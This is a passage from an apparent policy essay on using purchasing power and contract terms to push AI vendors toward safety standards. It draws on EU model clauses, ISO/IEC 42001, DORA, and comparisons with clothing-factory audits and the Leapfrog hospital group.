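European public buyers have a more detailed template. A group supported by the European Commission published model contract clauses for AI in 2023 and updated them in March 2025. The clauses draw on earlier terms from the city of Amsterdam. One version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as tools that help decide who receives public benefits. It covers risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security, and gives the buyer a right to audit. A lighter version is for other AI systems. Both are voluntary, and buyers attach them to an ordinary contract that deals with matters such as price and liability.

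The high-risk version closely follows the AI Act, so a vendor that already complies with the Act should be able to accept it at fairly little extra cost. It mainly lets the customer itself enforce duties that a regulator might be slow to pursue. The lighter version can have a larger effect, because it extends some of the same duties to products that the law leaves mostly unregulated.

Buyers can also use the clauses to combine their shares of the market without negotiating with one another. A city in Spain and a ministry in Finland can each attach the same text to its contracts, and a vendor can prepare one set of documents for both. How much buyers gain depends on how many of them use the text unchanged, which is unclear.

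### Contractors with one set of terms

A government that accounts for 1 per cent of spending in the AI market might have contractors that account for another 1.5 per cent through government projects and 4 per cent through their other work. With a flow-down limited to government projects, the standard covers 2.5 per cent of the market, and half the vendors in the starting case comply. If the contractors find it simpler to use the same terms throughout their business, the standard covers 6.5 per cent and every vendor complies.

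Contractors can have reason to go beyond the minimum, as some did when the Pentagon designated Anthropic. Tillipman expects them to pass on duties including incident reporting, cooperation with audits and limits on training with government data, even without a compulsory clause like the Energy Department's.

Small contractors may not be able to do this. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and gets its AI through a click-through agreement it can't negotiate. Under GSA's March draft, the company would have had to certify that its AI provider met every provision. The company's spending adds to the standard's buyer share only if it can move to a developer that accepts the terms. If developers could accept a standard once, publicly, such a company could choose among those that had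 accepted it without negotiating.

### What companies ask of AI suppliers

Before buying, large companies commonly review a supplier's security and ask for prompt notice of incidents, some right to audit and a promise not to train on their data. Many now also ask about ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. Certification covers an organisation's system for managing AI, not the safety of its models. To earn it, the organisation must show an outside auditor that it has a working system with assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and a process for correcting problems.

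| Requirement | What the buyer gets | What other people get |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Evidence that the vendor has a process for managing AI risks | Something, since the vendor must assess effects on individuals and society |
| Security review | Better protection for its data and systems | The same protection if they use the same product |
| Incident notice | A chance to limit its own losses | Little, unless the vendor tells them too |
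| Right to audit | A way to check the vendor's records and controls | Little, because the findings usually stay confidential |
| No training on the buyer's data | Confidentiality | Privacy for people whose records the buyer holds |

A bank worried about leaked account details has good reason to pay for security and reliability. It has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the same model would help a stranger design a weapon, because the bank would bear almost none of the harm. Companies acting in their own interest are therefore likely to support standards for security and reliability, but less likely to support standards for misuse by others. A government that wants tests for dangerous capabilities shouldn't count these companies' spending in its buyer share unless they have agreed to require those tests.

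Regulation can lead companies to require the same contract terms from their vendors. Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to put specified terms in their technology contracts. If an AI service supports a critical function, the contract must give the firm and its regulators rights of access, inspection and audit, and the firm must have a plan for exiting the contract. A vendor that wants to sell such services to European banks therefore faces the same demands from all of them, without the banks having to coordinate.

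The largest AI suppliers can easily meet a requirement for a certificate. Amazon's cloud business announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic followed in January 2025. Asking for one now does little to distinguish between the largest suppliers, though it may still lead a smaller supplier to set up a process it lacked.

There is little evidence that safety terms decide purchases when a cheaper or more capable product is available. In an open letter to suppliers in April 2025, Patrick Opet, the chief information security officer of JPMorgan Chase, complained that software companies were putting new features ahead of security. The bank is one of the world's largest corporate buyers of technology, but it evidently hadn't got what it wanted through its contracts alone. In a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, only 11 per cent of companies had changed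 their AI model vendor in the previous year, and performance drove decisions more than price. If companies that account for 20 per cent of spending in the market adopted a standard but could move only a tenth of their spending within a year, they could move only 2 per cent of the market's spending in that time.

Better evidence would come from purchases in which the vendor with the strongest safeguards was neither the cheapest nor the most capable. A company could record how often that vendor won and whether any bidder improved its terms after losing.

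### Enforcement in clothing factories and hospitals

Companies have set conditions for clothing factories for decades, and that experience suggests that a threat to withdraw orders matters more than the written standard. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards*, Matthew Amengual and Greg Distelhorst studied this at Gap, the US clothing retailer, which graded its suppliers' factories on working conditions. They compared factories that had narrowly failed with those that had narrowly passed, since the two groups should otherwise have been much alike.

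When Gap relied mainly on cooperation, a failing grade did little to improve a factory's later results. After Gap tied failing grades to lost orders, factories that narrowly failed improved more than those that narrowly passed. The auditors and the code of conduct mattered, but factories responded once the people placing orders were also involved. Estimating what share of a factory's sales a buyer needs to have this effect would require knowing Gap's share at each factory, which companies rarely publish.

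Rewards for compliance seem to be smaller. *Does Compliance Pay?*, a 2018 article by Distelhorst and Richard Locke, followed about 2,000 factories in 36 countries that sold through a large sourcing company. Factories that achieved compliance with social standards received about 4 per cent more orders a year on average, and most of the effect was in clothing. For a factory with $5 million of such orders and a 10 per cent margin, that would mean $20,000 of extra profit, which might pay for fire extinguishers and better records, but not for a large rise in wages.

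An AI buyer can learn from both results. If the safety team reviews vendors but the purchasing team is judged only on price and speed, vendors will soon notice that the purchasing team decides. A published rule that stops new orders after a failed test is likely to influence vendors more than a long questionnaire with no consequences.

In 2000, large US employers launched the Leapfrog Group to set a joint standard for hospitals. It asked hospitals to have doctors order drugs by computer, to staff intensive care with specialists, and to meet standards for certain high-risk procedures. Hospitals reported their progress in a voluntary survey, and Leapfrog published the results to help employers and patients choose hospitals.

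Computerised drug ordering spread slowly. In a survey that Ashish Jha and colleagues published in 2009, only 17 per cent of US hospitals had fully introduced it. Congress then offered hospitals large payments for using electronic records, including computerised ordering, and most had such a system within several years. Leapfrog may have helped define what a good hospital should do, but public money seems to have made more difference.

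Leapfrog's members were large in total but weak in any one place. The shares varied by hospital, but suppose its employers provided 10 per cent of a hospital's revenue and could persuade a tenth of their patients to go elsewhere. The hospital would risk 1 per cent of its revenue by ignoring the standard, while a new computer system could cost it millions. Employers also couldn't send someone with a heart attack to a better hospital 100 miles away. AI customers don't need a supplier nearby, but a company that has built its software around one model may be nearly as reluctant to switch.

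### Obstacles to buying together

*Free-riding.* Four buyers with 1.5 per cent of the market each can together get every vendor in the starting case to comply. If one drops out, the other three can still get 90 per cent of vendors to comply, so the buyer that left keeps most of the benefit and can buy from anyone. If a second leaves for the same reason, compliance falls to 60 per cent. The GovAI Coalition faces a mild version of this problem because non-members can use its templates and list of vendors, which does no harm if they also apply the terms. Testing is expensive, though, so a group could reserve detailed results for buyers that help to pay for it.

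Under antitrust law, companies that compete with one another have to be careful about agreeing on what to buy. US authorities once treated joint purchasing in health care as normally safe if the group bought less than 35 per cent of the product and the product made up less than 20 per cent of each member's revenue. They withdrew that guidance in 2023. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, joint purchasing is unlikely to cause concern if the group has no more than 15 per cent of the markets in which it buys and sells. These figures are well above the model's 5 per cent threshold, so a group's size alone needn't be a problem. Agreeing to refuse a named vendor is riskier than publishing a test and letting each company decide whether to require it.

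A shared standard can help small vendors by letting them answer one questionnaire instead of fifty, but it hurts them if the standard buyers agree on is expensive to meet. A certificate costing $60,000 a year would take half the profit of a vendor that sells $300,000 a year to public bodies at a 40 per cent margin. Buyers could split the cost of assessing small vendors or accept simpler evidence for low-risk products.

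*Dependence on a few suppliers.* Sharma and Adler warn that the leading AI companies may have more bargaining power than even a large group of cities. But having few suppliers can also help buyers. In a market of three equal vendors, the first to accept the terms of a group with 6 per cent of the market would receive sales worth 18 per cent of its revenue. The group has little bargaining power when one vendor's product is so much better that members won't give it up. If the best model saves a hospital chain $5 million a year more than the best compliant one, the vendor can reasonably expect the chain to grant itself an exemption. Members can make their threat to switch more believable by keeping a second, compliant supplier in regular use, though they then have to pay for two systems.
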